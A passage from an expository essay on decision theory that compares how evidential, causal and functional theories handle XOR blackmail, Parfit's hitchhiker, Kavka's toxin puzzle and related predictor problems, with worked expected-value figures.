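Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that you will do nothing and a 10% chance of each kind of tinkering. The system's overall chance of working is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, but its chance of working given that you do nothing is 0.95. EDT still recommends doing nothing, and an EDT agent has to say that going to the film raises the chance that the system will work.

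An evidentialist can respond by adding your act to the diagram and giving the system a separate probability distribution for each act. Vassend replies that you would then be using two sets of probabilities, one for the undisturbed system and one for the system as you might affect it, and that only causal reasoning explains the difference between them. If EDT may use any probabilities, including ones built by causal reasoning, it no longer differs from CDT. This objection is fair for the smoking lesion, where one could simply stipulate that smoking is no evidence of cancer. It is less convincing for the computer. You formed your view of how well the machine works during weeks when you left it alone, so your 95% was already the probability given that you leave it alone, and you can see that without a theory of causation. Vassend's argument challenges EDT's explanation of why its verdict is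 right, but not the verdict itself.

### When does a trait become a prediction?

The predictor who looks only at eye colour, described earlier, is an intermediate case between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion. Suppose that brown-eyed people are as common as blue-eyed people, that 99% of brown-eyed people take one box, and that the predictor fills the opaque box for anyone with brown eyes. An EDT agent who has never learned her own eye colour faces the same probabilities as in Newcomb's problem, so she takes one box. Once she looks in a mirror, the correlation disappears and she takes both, even if she has no insight into her motives. An FDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she knows her eye colour.

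Yet *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where this predictor appears, also claims that a reliable predictor's forecast depends on your procedure whatever method she uses, even if she just looks you up in an appointment book, as Death might. The two claims are compatible only if "reliable" means more than having a good record. The eye-colour predictor has an excellent record with the general population, but she will be wrong about every brown-eyed FDT agent who knows her method, because they all take both boxes. An infallible appointment book would be right about those agents too.

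William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes this point with predictors who seem closer to the eye-colour case than to a simulation. One knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, another has seen how you behaved in the past, and a third has painted the transparent box your favourite colour. None of them runs anything like your procedure, so FDT would apparently tell you to take both boxes, although the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a reason to adopt FDT.

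The nationality example adds little to the eye colour example, since even EDT tells a Scot who knows she is Scottish to take the extra thousand. The example of a predictor who knows your past is a better challenge. But if you made your earlier choices with the same procedure you use now, a record of them resembles a printout from the second calculator, and FDT might count the forecast as dependent on you.

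MacAskill also considers cases between the two extremes. Suppose a physical process, such as the action of a gene, inclines people to one-box and also directly causes there to be money in their opaque box. FDT recommends taking both boxes, as it recommends smoking. (An EDT agent would agree if she could feel the inclination, since her choice would then give her no further evidence about the money.) Suppose instead that someone examines the gene, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts money in the box for that reason. FDT presumably then recommends one-boxing. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that this extra step should matter so much. One can also imagine a series of cases in which the person filling the box understands less and less of what they are doing, and FDT's recommendation must change somewhere in that series.

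A sudden flip in FDT's advice is not a serious objection in itself, since CDT's advice also flips if a small wire lets the agent's choice change the contents of the box. And if FDT allows dependence to come in degrees, the flip happens at an ordinary threshold, like the one for the predictor's accuracy. With Newcomb's prizes, FDT recommends one-boxing if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the contents follow the output of the agent's procedure, and the contents are otherwise fixed.

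It is harder to say what that chance is. Suppose a clerk looks up each agent's gene on a chart and fills the boxes of everyone the chart lists as a one-boxer. The clerk need not understand the chart. If a scientist made the chart by working out how a carrier of each gene would reason about the boxes, it records the result of the agent's own reasoning, and FDT should treat it as a forecast. If she made it by counting what earlier carriers chose, it depends on the agent's procedure only to the extent that those carriers reasoned as the agent does. FDT had the same difficulty with the cousin in the prisoner's dilemma.

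## Blackmail by letter: XOR blackmail and its relatives

The tickle defense protects EDT when a common cause works through a motive the agent can notice. XOR blackmail gets around the defense by linking the bad news to the act itself.

A homeowner has heard a rumor that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true. She also forecasts, without error, whether he would pay her $1,000 if he received a certain letter. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

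1. The house has no termites, and he will pay.
2. The house has termites, and he will not pay.

The letter explains this rule. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two claims is true.) This isn't blackmail in the ordinary sense, because the predictor doesn't threaten to do anything. Whether the letter arrives depends on the condition of the house and on what its owner would do.

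| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Owner would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if he pays, he has no termites and loses $1,000, and if he refuses, he has termites and loses $1,000,000. He therefore pays.

A CDT agent treats the state of the house as fixed. If his credence in termites is *p*, refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 × *p* and paying costs $1,000 more, so he refuses. Once he knows that he will refuse, he is certain that he has termites, but paying would still cost $1,000 more, so his decision is stable.

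An FDT agent refuses for a different reason. In his graph, the output of his procedure affects whether he pays and whether the letter arrives, but not whether he has termites. Becoming a payer would only change the circumstances in which he gets the letter. Suppose he has termites and has refused to pay. If asked what would have happened had he paid, he answers that the predictor would have foreseen this and sent no letter. A CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come and he would have lost another $1,000. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, the CDT agent is imagining that an infallible predictor made a mistake.

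### The cost of being a payer

If the chance of termites is 1%, an owner who would pay loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average. An owner who would refuse loses $10,000. A UDT agent compares these figures and refuses. (The equations in *Cheating Death in Damascus* give $11,000 for payers because they charge the $1,000 even to payers with termites, who never get the letter. The verdict is the same.)

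The gap is small only because the demand is small, and EDT recommends paying any sum below $1,000,000. The case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), where Soares and Fallenstein call it Evidential Blackmail and use much larger sums. In their version, an AI system that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who has read its source code sends it a letter of the same kind, demanding $100 million. Before any letter is sent, a system that would refuse expects to lose $0.6 million, and one that would pay expects to lose $100.2 million.

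In the termite case, an EDT agent pays as long as the predictor is more than about 51.3% accurate. If the predictor's forecasts are right 99% of the time and she applies her rule to the forecast, half of the refusers who get the letter have termites, compared with about one in 10,000 of the payers who get it.

### Why self-knowledge doesn't help

Self-knowledge doesn't help the homeowner the way noticing the craving helps the smoker, because the letter links termites to whether he pays, whatever his reasons. Suppose he is 99.9% sure that he will pay, and so almost sure that his house has no termites. When he considers refusing, he still has to suppose that the letter is true and that he doesn't pay. That would mean he has termites, so he pays.

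EDT lets the agent refuse to pay only if he is already certain that he will refuse, as with two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares, following James Joyce, object that a theory of rational choice shouldn't need someone else to work out the best act and convince the agent that he will choose it.

They also say that requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, but that is true only if the predictor forecasts the payment itself rather than the decision to pay. Richard Jeffrey's version of the requirement asks which act looks best given a final decision, which the agent might fail to carry out. If the predictor also foresees such failures, refusing still means termites, so paying is ratifiable. If she forecasts only the decision, holding it fixed also fixes whether there are termites, so paying wastes $1,000 and only refusing is ratifiable. In that case the requirement does stop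 EDT from paying, but it also makes EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Comparing people who hold the letter

The best defense of paying is that the homeowner should compare himself with other people who get the letter. Those who pay lose $1,000, while those who refuse lose $1,000,000. One-boxers argue similarly when they ask two-boxers why they aren't rich.

Suppose 10,000 owners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 houses in each group have termites. The letter goes to 9,900 payers, all with sound houses, and to 100 refusers, all with termites. Comparing only the recipients leaves out the 100 payers who have termites and the 9,900 refusers who lose nothing. In total, the payers lose $109.9 million and the refusers $100 million. The payers who got the letter are better off than the refusers who got it because the predictor chose whom to write to, and their willingness to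 pay didn't prevent any infestations.

An evidential theorist can reply that the homeowner isn't choosing for 10,000 people. He has the letter, and EDT always tells an agent to use the evidence he has. But paying conflicts with his earlier judgment. Before any letter could arrive, EDT would have told him to pay up to $990 for a binding commitment to refuse. A causal theorist is poorly placed to press this objection, since a CDT agent would pay to commit to one-boxing before a Newcomb forecast, yet two-box without the commitment. Defenders of FDT or UDT can press it more strongly because their agents refuse without a commitment.

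A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argues that losing to a blackmailer doesn't show that EDT is a bad theory, because an attacker could single out the followers of any theory. But the predictor in XOR blackmail profits from anyone who would pay, whichever theory they follow. The reader adds that people who pay to recover from ransomware often think they did the right thing. They may be right, but their payment gets their files back, whereas the homeowner's payment does nothing about termites.

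### A causal agent that learns to pay

CDT refuses because, in its causal graph, paying can't affect the termites. An agent that has to learn the graph may get it wrong. One design for such an agent uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, including claims about what a program will do. The agent faces a problem repeatedly. In a small share of rounds, which it can't predict, it experiments by taking an act it would otherwise avoid. It then values each act only by the results of these experiments. This is supposed to work like a randomized trial and remove the correlations that mislead EDT.

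Suppose this agent faces XOR blackmail with a 1% chance of disaster, and the researcher demands half of what the disaster would cost. The researcher can foresee the agent's experiments, so when the agent gets the letter, there is no disaster if it experiments with paying and there is one if it experiments with refusing. The agent learns that it loses less when it pays, so it pays.

This counts against the way the agent learns, not CDT's formula. The trial isn't randomized, because the researcher foresees its result before deciding whether to send the letter. If she could predict the agent no better than it can predict itself, the agent would apparently refuse to pay.

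The result also depends on how the agent experiments. Suppose it experiments by refusing whenever it becomes too confident that it will pay, and disasters are rarer than these experiments. If it paid often, nearly every letter would come in a round where it was about to pay. On seeing a letter, it would then be almost certain that it would pay, so it would refuse. It therefore ends up refusing nearly always, which is the right act, but its reason, that it was too sure it would pay, is absurd.

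### Paying for better news without a predictor

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news but think he relied on the wrong case, Newcomb's problem. The right choice in that problem is disputed, and some theories recommend one-boxing without valuing acts as news. These include FDT and Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, on which an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life.

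Isaacs and Levinstein also find fault with later cases. In one, an agent facing Newcomb's problem pays $1 to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box, because she knows that she would take both boxes if she saw. The payment at least stops her from later making a choice that she now regards as worse. Frank Arntzenius describes a predictor who forecasts whether an agent's bets will win, but there an EDT agent only tends to lose money in the long run. In a complicated case from Ian Wells, an EDT agent is certain to end up poorer than a CDT agent. Isaacs and Levinstein object that the two agents have different beliefs about what they will do, and so don't face the same problem. They accept that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge, but they want a case with no exotic predictor in which the agent tampers with the evidence directly.

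In one case, kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will release John unharmed, and if tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round he sees a light. The light is red with a probability of 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Otherwise it is green. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he would make the same choice each time he saw red. He now sees a red light.

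Counting lights is the easiest way to see the effect of paying. Suppose 200 prisoners would pay and 200 wouldn't, and the coin lands each way for half of each group. Of the 100 payers whose coin landed heads, 10 see red in the first round, pay, and see red again. Another 9 see green and then red, for a total of 29 red lights. The other figures come from the same method.

| | Red lights after heads | Red lights after tails | Share of red lights that come after tails |
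|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who don't pay | 20 | 180 | 90% |
| Prisoners who pay | 29 | 189 | 86.7% |

If John takes each red light as equally likely to be the one he is seeing, his chance of torture is 86.7% given that he pays and 90% given that he doesn't. That difference is worth more than a dollar to him, so EDT tells him to pay. However, the kidnappers torture half of those who pay and half of those who don't. Paying only produces more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of torture. CDT and FDT tell him to keep his money, because neither his act nor the output of his procedure affects the coin.

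A skeptic might object to counting lights, since on one minority view seeing red tells John only that he sees red at least once. His chance of torture would then be about 84% whether or not he pays, so EDT wouldn't recommend paying. Isaacs and Levinstein respond by adding a second coin, which makes the light bright in one round and dim in the other. John then never has the same experience twice, and they argue that all the major views agree on the figures of 86.7% and 90%. The tickle defense doesn't change EDT's recommendation either, because the result depends on whether John pays, not on what inclines him to. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that a ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's verdict, but they doubt that such requirements are sound because some problems have no ratifiable act.

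This is a better counterexample than XOR blackmail because the defense based on comparing people in the same position is weaker against it. Among homeowners who hold the letter, payers lose less, but among prisoners who see at least one red light, payers are tortured exactly as often as the others. They look better off only if one counts lights instead of people. The story is more artificial, though Isaacs and Levinstein note that a twin who chooses as John does could replace the memory loss.

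A similar question about counting arises in XOR blackmail if the predictor works by simulating the homeowner. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, observes that if a predictor simulates someone, that person can't tell whether he is the simulation, and argues that this makes decision theories reason in a more updateless way. For EDT, the effect depends on what the homeowner takes the letter to show. If he learns from it only that he reads it at least once, which the simulation guarantees, it is no evidence of termites and he refuses. If he instead counts readings as John counts lights, his chance of termites is about 2% when he refuses and 0.5% when he pays, so he pays.

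### Threats aimed at people who give in

In Soares and Fallenstein's Counterfactual Blackmail, unlike in XOR blackmail, the payment prevents damage. A researcher has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and an AI trading system at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, only a payment of $100 million from the system within a day can stop it. She releases it only if she is quite sure that the system will pay.

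Once the virus is out, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because the $100 million payment is less than the $150 million in damage. But the researcher released the virus only because she expected the agent to pay. She would never have threatened an agent she expected to refuse, so FDT and UDT recommend refusing. For someone designing a system that might face such threats, CDT also recommends building it to refuse, although it recommends that the system itself pay once threatened.

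Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with smaller sums, Mechanical Blackmail, in which a program will publish a secret that costs the victim $1,000,000 unless he pays $1,000. Suppose the blackmailer always threatens payers and mistakenly threatens 0.09% of refusers. Payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $900 on average, so FDT recommends refusing. If her error rate is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. (Yudkowsky and Soares say an FDT agent pays at a rate of 0.011%, apparently a slip for 0.11%.) A small error rate is therefore enough for FDT to recommend paying when the demand is tiny compared with the damage. With the sums in Counterfactual Blackmail, by contrast, refusing is better unless the researcher threatens more than two-thirds of refusers.

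An FDT agent who is threatened by mistake still refuses to pay, even though he knows that the blackmailer misjudged him and that paying $1,000 would save him $1,000,000. He refuses because a policy of refusing does better on average. Schwarz discusses a blackmail case in his criticism of FDT.

### Retro blackmail

CDT agents can protect themselves from such threats by committing to refuse before the blackmailer studies them. Soares and Fallenstein devised Retro Blackmail to defeat this solution. The virus and the sums are the same, but the researcher now has a copy of the AI system's original source code. After she obtains it, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. She knows about this chance and accounts for it in her forecast.

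The system would benefit from rewriting itself so that it can't pay, because the researcher would foresee this from the original code and not release the virus. A CDT system declines because it reasons that her forecast depends on the old code, which nothing it does now can change. If the chance that she releases the virus is *d*, a system that can't pay expects to lose $150 million × *d*, and one that can pay expects to lose $100 million × *d*. The change therefore never looks worthwhile to a CDT system, which would even spend $49 million to avoid being changed if it were sure that the virus was coming.

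An EDT system that doesn't yet know whether the researcher has released the virus should rewrite itself to refuse payment, because doing so is strong evidence that she foresaw the change and held back. An FDT system would also make the change, because it treats her forecast as depending on the same procedure it is now running, but it would refuse to pay even without the change.

Choosing policies instead of acts doesn't fully protect CDT from blackmail. A causal agent that follows the best policy refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that it still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the researcher's forecast as independent of its choice. Committing earlier wouldn't help, since the forecast is based on the original code, which predates the system's first decision. Even on its first day, a CDT system would turn down the commitment because it would see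 the forecast as already fixed.

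## Rewards for an earlier intention: Parfit's hitchhiker and the toxin puzzle

Parfit's hitchhiker comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A driver rescues only people she expects to pay, whereas the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail harms only people she expects to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares give a version of the hitchhiker case with higher stakes and exact figures.

An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take him to the city if he agrees to visit a cash machine there and give her $1,000. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. He values his survival at $1,000,000. Once she has driven him to the city, should he pay her?

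A CDT agent keeps the money, because he is already safe and paying would only make him $1,000 poorer. An EDT agent keeps it too, because he already knows that he has been rescued, so paying can't be evidence of it. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, an EDT agent pays, because the letter leaves it open whether the house has termites and paying is evidence that it doesn't.

However, these agents rarely reach the city. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agents know themselves well enough to foresee that they would refuse to pay. Either agent would gladly bind himself to pay, but if he can't, his promise is a lie, and the driver will probably detect it and leave.

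The story doesn't include how often the driver mistakes an honest promise for a lie. If she is right 99% of the time about honest and dishonest promises alike, the expected losses are as follows.

| | Driver takes him | Driver leaves him | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| He would pay | 99%, loses $1,000 | 1%, loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| He would refuse | 1%, loses nothing | 99%, loses $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

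If the driver never doubts an honest promise, a hitchhiker who would pay loses only $1,000. Even if she sometimes doubts honest promises and believes false ones, hitchhikers who would pay do better than those who wouldn't, as long as she is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

In an earlier version by Yudkowsky, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is a perfectly selfish reasoner who is also Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading tiny facial movements. The same entry notes that the problem needs only a driver who is fairly good at reading faces. If the agent values his life at $1,000,000, being someone who pays is worthwhile even if it raises his chance of rescue by only a little over 0.1 percentage points.

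An FDT agent pays. The output of his decision procedure in the city also affects the driver's judgment, because he knows in the desert what he would do in the city, and she can tell whether his promise matches that. His expected loss is $10,990 if the output is "pay" and $990,000 if it is "refuse."

This calculation leaves out his knowledge that he has already reached the city. In an ordinary causal graph, the effects of an act lie in its future, so an agent can't have observed them before she chooses. In FDT's graph, the rescue he has already observed depends on the output. If he held the rescue fixed while varying the output, refusing would leave him in the city with an extra $1,000, and FDT would agree with CDT. To recommend paying, FDT has to use the observation only to identify which output he is choosing, and then calculate as if he didn't know that he had been rescued. The same treatment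 of observations produces FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem with both boxes visible, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker.

They say that many people judge paying to be the rational choice, which would count against both older theories. But they concede that the judgment may be partly moral, since someone who refuses betrays a person who saved his life. The case would be better evidence for FDT if people had the same intuition about an agent who doesn't care about fairness or gratitude.

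### What Parfit used the case to show

In Parfit's own version, the narrator's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, though his life isn't in danger. He offers the only other driver a great reward to take him home, but he can pay it only when they get there. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He and the driver both know that he would break his promise, so he spends the night in the desert.

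Parfit was examining the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each person's supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible, and that it is irrational for him to do what he believes will be worse for himself. The narrator never acts irrationally by this standard, yet he would be better off if he were disposed to keep his promises even when keeping them would be worse for him.

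Parfit gives a more ordinary example. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is to write good books, and she sometimes works until she collapses. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. If her interests depend on her happiness, she is better off with a desire that sometimes makes her act against them.

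Parfit doesn't think such cases refute the Self-interest Theory. Under the theory, the narrator should become trustworthy if he can, rather than remain someone who never does what he believes will be worse for him, because the change would benefit him. If he could change and doesn't, the theory is no more to blame than a doctor whose patient dies after ignoring advice to move to a healthier climate.

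Even if the narrator becomes trustworthy and pays the driver, the theory still implies that paying is irrational. So it implies that he should make himself disposed to act irrationally. Parfit argues that any plausible theory must sometimes have this kind of implication. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The robber will probably kill the whole family either way, to stop them from identifying his car. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says he loves his children and begs the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality", because taking the drug was rational even though what the man does under its influence isn't.

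Parfit also considers someone who has made himself *believe* that a kind of act is rational. The narrator shares an island with a man who has a bomb and always carries out his threats. The man forces the narrator to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The narrator ends this by becoming someone who ignores threats and believes that ignoring them is always rational. One day the man forgets about the change and demands a coconut. The narrator refuses, and the man blows them both up. Parfit says that it was rational to acquire the belief, but irrational to refuse the coconut.

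The coconut case is a harder challenge to FDT than the robbery. In the robbery, the drug bypasses the man's reasoning, so his raving isn't the output of his decision procedure, and FDT doesn't have to call it rational. But an FDT agent who expected such mistakes to be rare enough would refuse the demand for the coconut, just as he would refuse a blackmailer who had threatened him by mistake. Parfit can agree that a policy of refusing is best and still call this refusal irrational.

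The dispute is partly about whether a correct theory must recommend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to, and they object to CDT because a CDT agent would choose to stop using it in future problems. Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it tells people to believe some other theory, and he denies that this shows the theory to be false. He thinks we can't assume that the best theory of rationality is also the best one to believe. This seems right, so a defender of FDT needs a further argument that the only standard for rational acts is the success of the procedures that produce them.

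### Kavka's offer

The hitchhiker gets his reward before he has to act. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Gregory Kavka (1983) describes an offer in which the reward depends only on the intention to act. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but cause no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you are sure works will detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your bank account hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

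The million dollars is harder to get than it first looks. If you plan to collect the money and then not drink the toxin, you don't intend to drink it. Planning to form the intention now and drop it after midnight has the same problem.

Kavka then rules out the obvious tricks. The billionaire's contract forbids you to give yourself an extra reason to drink, such as by signing a contract that gives all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't, or by hiring someone to kill you if you don't. It also forbids you to have a hypnotist implant the intention or to make yourself forget the facts. Kavka also excludes a record in which earlier winners all drank the toxin, which would make the offer look like Newcomb's problem. You are the first person to receive the offer or, in a variant, earlier winners drank less often than earlier losers.

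Kavka argues that without a trick, you can't form the intention, or would find it extremely difficult. By the afternoon, the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking won't change that. You will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you know this at midnight and expect to act on your reasons, you expect not to drink. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but no reason to drink. Kavka sees an intention as a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, rather than a command you can give yourself. He compares intentions to beliefs, because your reasons for acting limit what you can intend in a similar way to how your evidence limits what you can believe.

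Parfit says almost the same about the hitchhiker. Deciding to keep his promise would get the narrator home, but according to Parfit, the narrator can't decide to do what he knows he won't do.

CDT and EDT agents don't drink the toxin in the afternoon, since they already know whether they have the money. If forming an intention counts as an act, CDT recommends intending at midnight to drink, because that would cause the payment. But an agent who can foresee that CDT will recommend against drinking can't form that intention.

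### Gauthier's reason to drink

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier argues that a rational person drinks the toxin. He begins with an example adapted from David Hume, in which two farmers would each do better if they brought in both harvests together. One farmer's crops are ready first, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once his neighbor has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbor can tell whether he is sincere. If the first farmer thinks a rational person does whatever is best for himself at the time, he can't sincerely offer to help, and each of them harvests alone.

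Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. He proposes that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends, and that an act is rational if such a way of deliberating supports it. A farmer who will return help can sincerely offer to do so, and he is better off than one who can't.

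This doesn't mean he should keep every commitment. Gauthier's test is whether keeping it will leave him better off than if he had never made any. Suppose someone promises to attend a trivial meeting and then remembers he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. The promise was foolish, so he may break it. But if he offers $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50, he should still pay, as long as the thing is worth $100 to him. He could have made a better offer, but he is no worse off than if he had made none.

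The hitchhiker passes this test easily, since paying leaves him $1,000 poorer but alive. Someone who drinks the toxin after winning the million also passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. So Gauthier's agent drinks, and she can form the intention at midnight because she knows then that she will drink.

To persuade people who find this mad, Gauthier asks them to imagine that, before midnight, you could have yourself strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. If the donor accepted this as proof of your intention, the money would be worth a miserable night as well as the illness. Making up your mind to drink would earn the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too.

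The comparison shows that deciding to drink would be worthwhile if you could do it. It doesn't show that drinking is rational, because the straps work whatever you think in the morning, whereas a decision works only if you don't reverse it. Gauthier anticipates this reply from an objector who, he says, might be Parfit. The objector compares acts with beliefs, arguing that just as a belief can be useful and still be false, being someone who drinks can be useful even though drinking is irrational.

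Gauthier rejects the comparison with belief. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how people reason. He sees no similar standard that deliberation about particular acts must aim to meet, so he thinks we may judge deliberation by its overall results. A critic can answer that the obvious standard is whether an act will make one's life go best from now on. Gauthier grants that this standard exists but denies that it defines rationality, because a person who always follows it does worse by her own aims. He argues that an account on which rational deliberation defeats its own aim is a poor choice when another is available, though he doesn't claim that the critic contradicts himself.

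Gauthier's account and UDT both recommend paying the driver, but they differ on threats. Suppose two neighbors each pay $100 to maintain a shared lane. One wants to stop paying, and the other threatens to let the lane fall apart if he does. She would lose $500 without the lane, but could maintain it alone for $200. If a sincere threat has a 95% chance of working, its expected cost is 0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $500 = $120, compared with $200 if she makes no threat and he stops paying. An agent who judges policies ex ante should therefore be ready to carry out the threat. But if the threat fails, carrying it out costs her $500, which is worse than if she had never made it. By Gauthier's test she shouldn't carry it out, so she can't sincerely make it. Gauthier notes that this would make his own earlier defense of deterrence mistaken.

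### Bratman and the value of keeping to a plan

Michael Bratman, a philosopher who studies intention and planning, disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin, but he thinks plans still have value once the time to act arrives. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (2009) says that people settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in later, which lets them organize their lives and coordinate with others. Plans would be of little use for this if people reconsidered them at every step.

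Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present Bratman's view as a response to two others. Both assume that you can rationally intend an act only if you expect that performing it will be rational. On the first, called sophistication, what is rational depends on how you rank your options when you act, so you can't rationally intend to resist a temptation that you know will change your ranking. On the second, strong resolution, it depends on how you ranked them when you made the plan. This lets you resist temptation, but it treats you like a machine carrying out instructions. According to Alberts's *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman objects that resolution would leave people unable to change their choices in response to a new ranking.

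Bratman adds a no-regret condition, on which you should keep to a plan if, at the end, you would be glad you had kept to it and would regret it if you hadn't. Suppose someone plans to have one glass of wine with dinner, knowing that after the first she will briefly prefer a second. The next morning, she will be glad if she stopped at one and will regret it if she didn't, so she should stop.

Drinking the toxin fails Bratman's condition. Someone who drinks it will be ill and will know that he would have kept the million without drinking, and he would have had nothing to regret if he hadn't drunk it. So the condition gives him no reason to drink, and if he can foresee this, he can't form the intention to drink it.

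The condition seems to give the selfish hitchhiker no reason to pay either. He will be glad the driver rescued him, but not that he gave up the $1,000, unless he cares about keeping his word. The condition explains why people should resist temptation without committing them to painful acts that no longer serve any purpose, but a selfish hitchhiker who followed it would be left in the desert.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman allows that a good habit of not reconsidering plans can make it rational to follow a plan without thinking about it again. He limits this claim to avoid "rule-worship", J. J. C. Smart's term for following a useful rule even when breaking it would plainly be better. Someone who looks at the vial and sees that drinking would achieve nothing seems to have already reconsidered the plan.

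### A prize out of reach

If Gauthier is wrong, a clear-headed person can't win the million, and a theorist can accept this. A rational person also couldn't collect a prize for believing that the Earth is flat, and nobody thinks this shows that our standards for belief are faulty. Kavka's comparison of intention with belief suggests treating his prize the same way.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because nothing prevents you from drinking the toxin, and Kavka says that you would be willing to suffer the illness to earn the million. If you were going to drink it, you could intend to without deceiving yourself. Someone who wants to believe that the Earth is flat has no similar option, since she can't make the Earth flat.

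Philosophers also disagree about what stops you from forming the intention. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, says the difficulty is determining whether the obstacle is in the nature of intention, in what rationality allows, or in both. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes how Gauthier connects a rational intention with a rational act, and critically examines Kavka's conclusions.

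The puzzle still arises when the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models the offer with a fallible lie detector and finds that the course that comes out best in his model is irrational. He cites estimates that current methods are right 70% to 80% of the time. At 75%, someone who sincerely states the intention wins three times in four, for an average of $750,000, while someone who lies about it wins once in four, for an average of $250,000.

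### Predicting an act and detecting a state of mind

The toxin prize depends only on what you intend at midnight. The hitchhiker's reward is supposed to depend on what he will do, but a driver who detects lies is also examining a state of mind. Suppose the hitchhiker honestly expects to pay, then changes his mind at the cash machine. He told no lie, so the driver takes him 99% of the time, and his expected loss is $10,000, $990 less than a payer's. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that the agents know what they would do. They also describe the driver as predicting payment, and a true predictor would foresee the change of mind and leave him behind.

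Kavka allows the agent to change her mind after midnight, so FDT's recommendation depends on how she forms her intention. Suppose she forms it by working out what her decision procedure will output in the afternoon. If that output were "don't drink", she would not have intended to drink at midnight and would not have received the million, so FDT recommends drinking in this case.

Even a weak dependence can make drinking the better choice. Suppose a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000, and she would drink only if the money had arrived. Let *a* be the probability that she forms the intention if her procedure would output "drink", and *b* the probability if it would output "don't drink". Drinking is worth $990,000 × *a* and not drinking is worth $1,000,000 × *b*. If *b* is 50%, she should drink as long as *a* is above about 50.5%.

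FDT and Gauthier's account disagree if *a* and *b* are equal. Suppose she mutters "I will drink that toxin" until she sincerely intends to, and this would have worked just as well whatever she was going to do in the afternoon. By Gauthier's test she should drink, because keeping the commitment still leaves her better off than if she had never made it. An FDT agent would not drink, since nothing she wants depends on it.

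## Newcomb's problem with both boxes visible

A hitchhiker who follows FDT pays his driver although he already knows he has been rescued. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent also knows the result of a prediction about her before she chooses. Both boxes are transparent, and box A holds $1,000. A predictor with a 99% record has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the million, and the question is whether she should leave the $1,000 behind.

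Yudkowsky and Soares credit the case to Drescher (2006). Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points to an earlier version by Gibbard and Harper, in which the subject takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people think the agent should take both boxes.

### What each theory recommends

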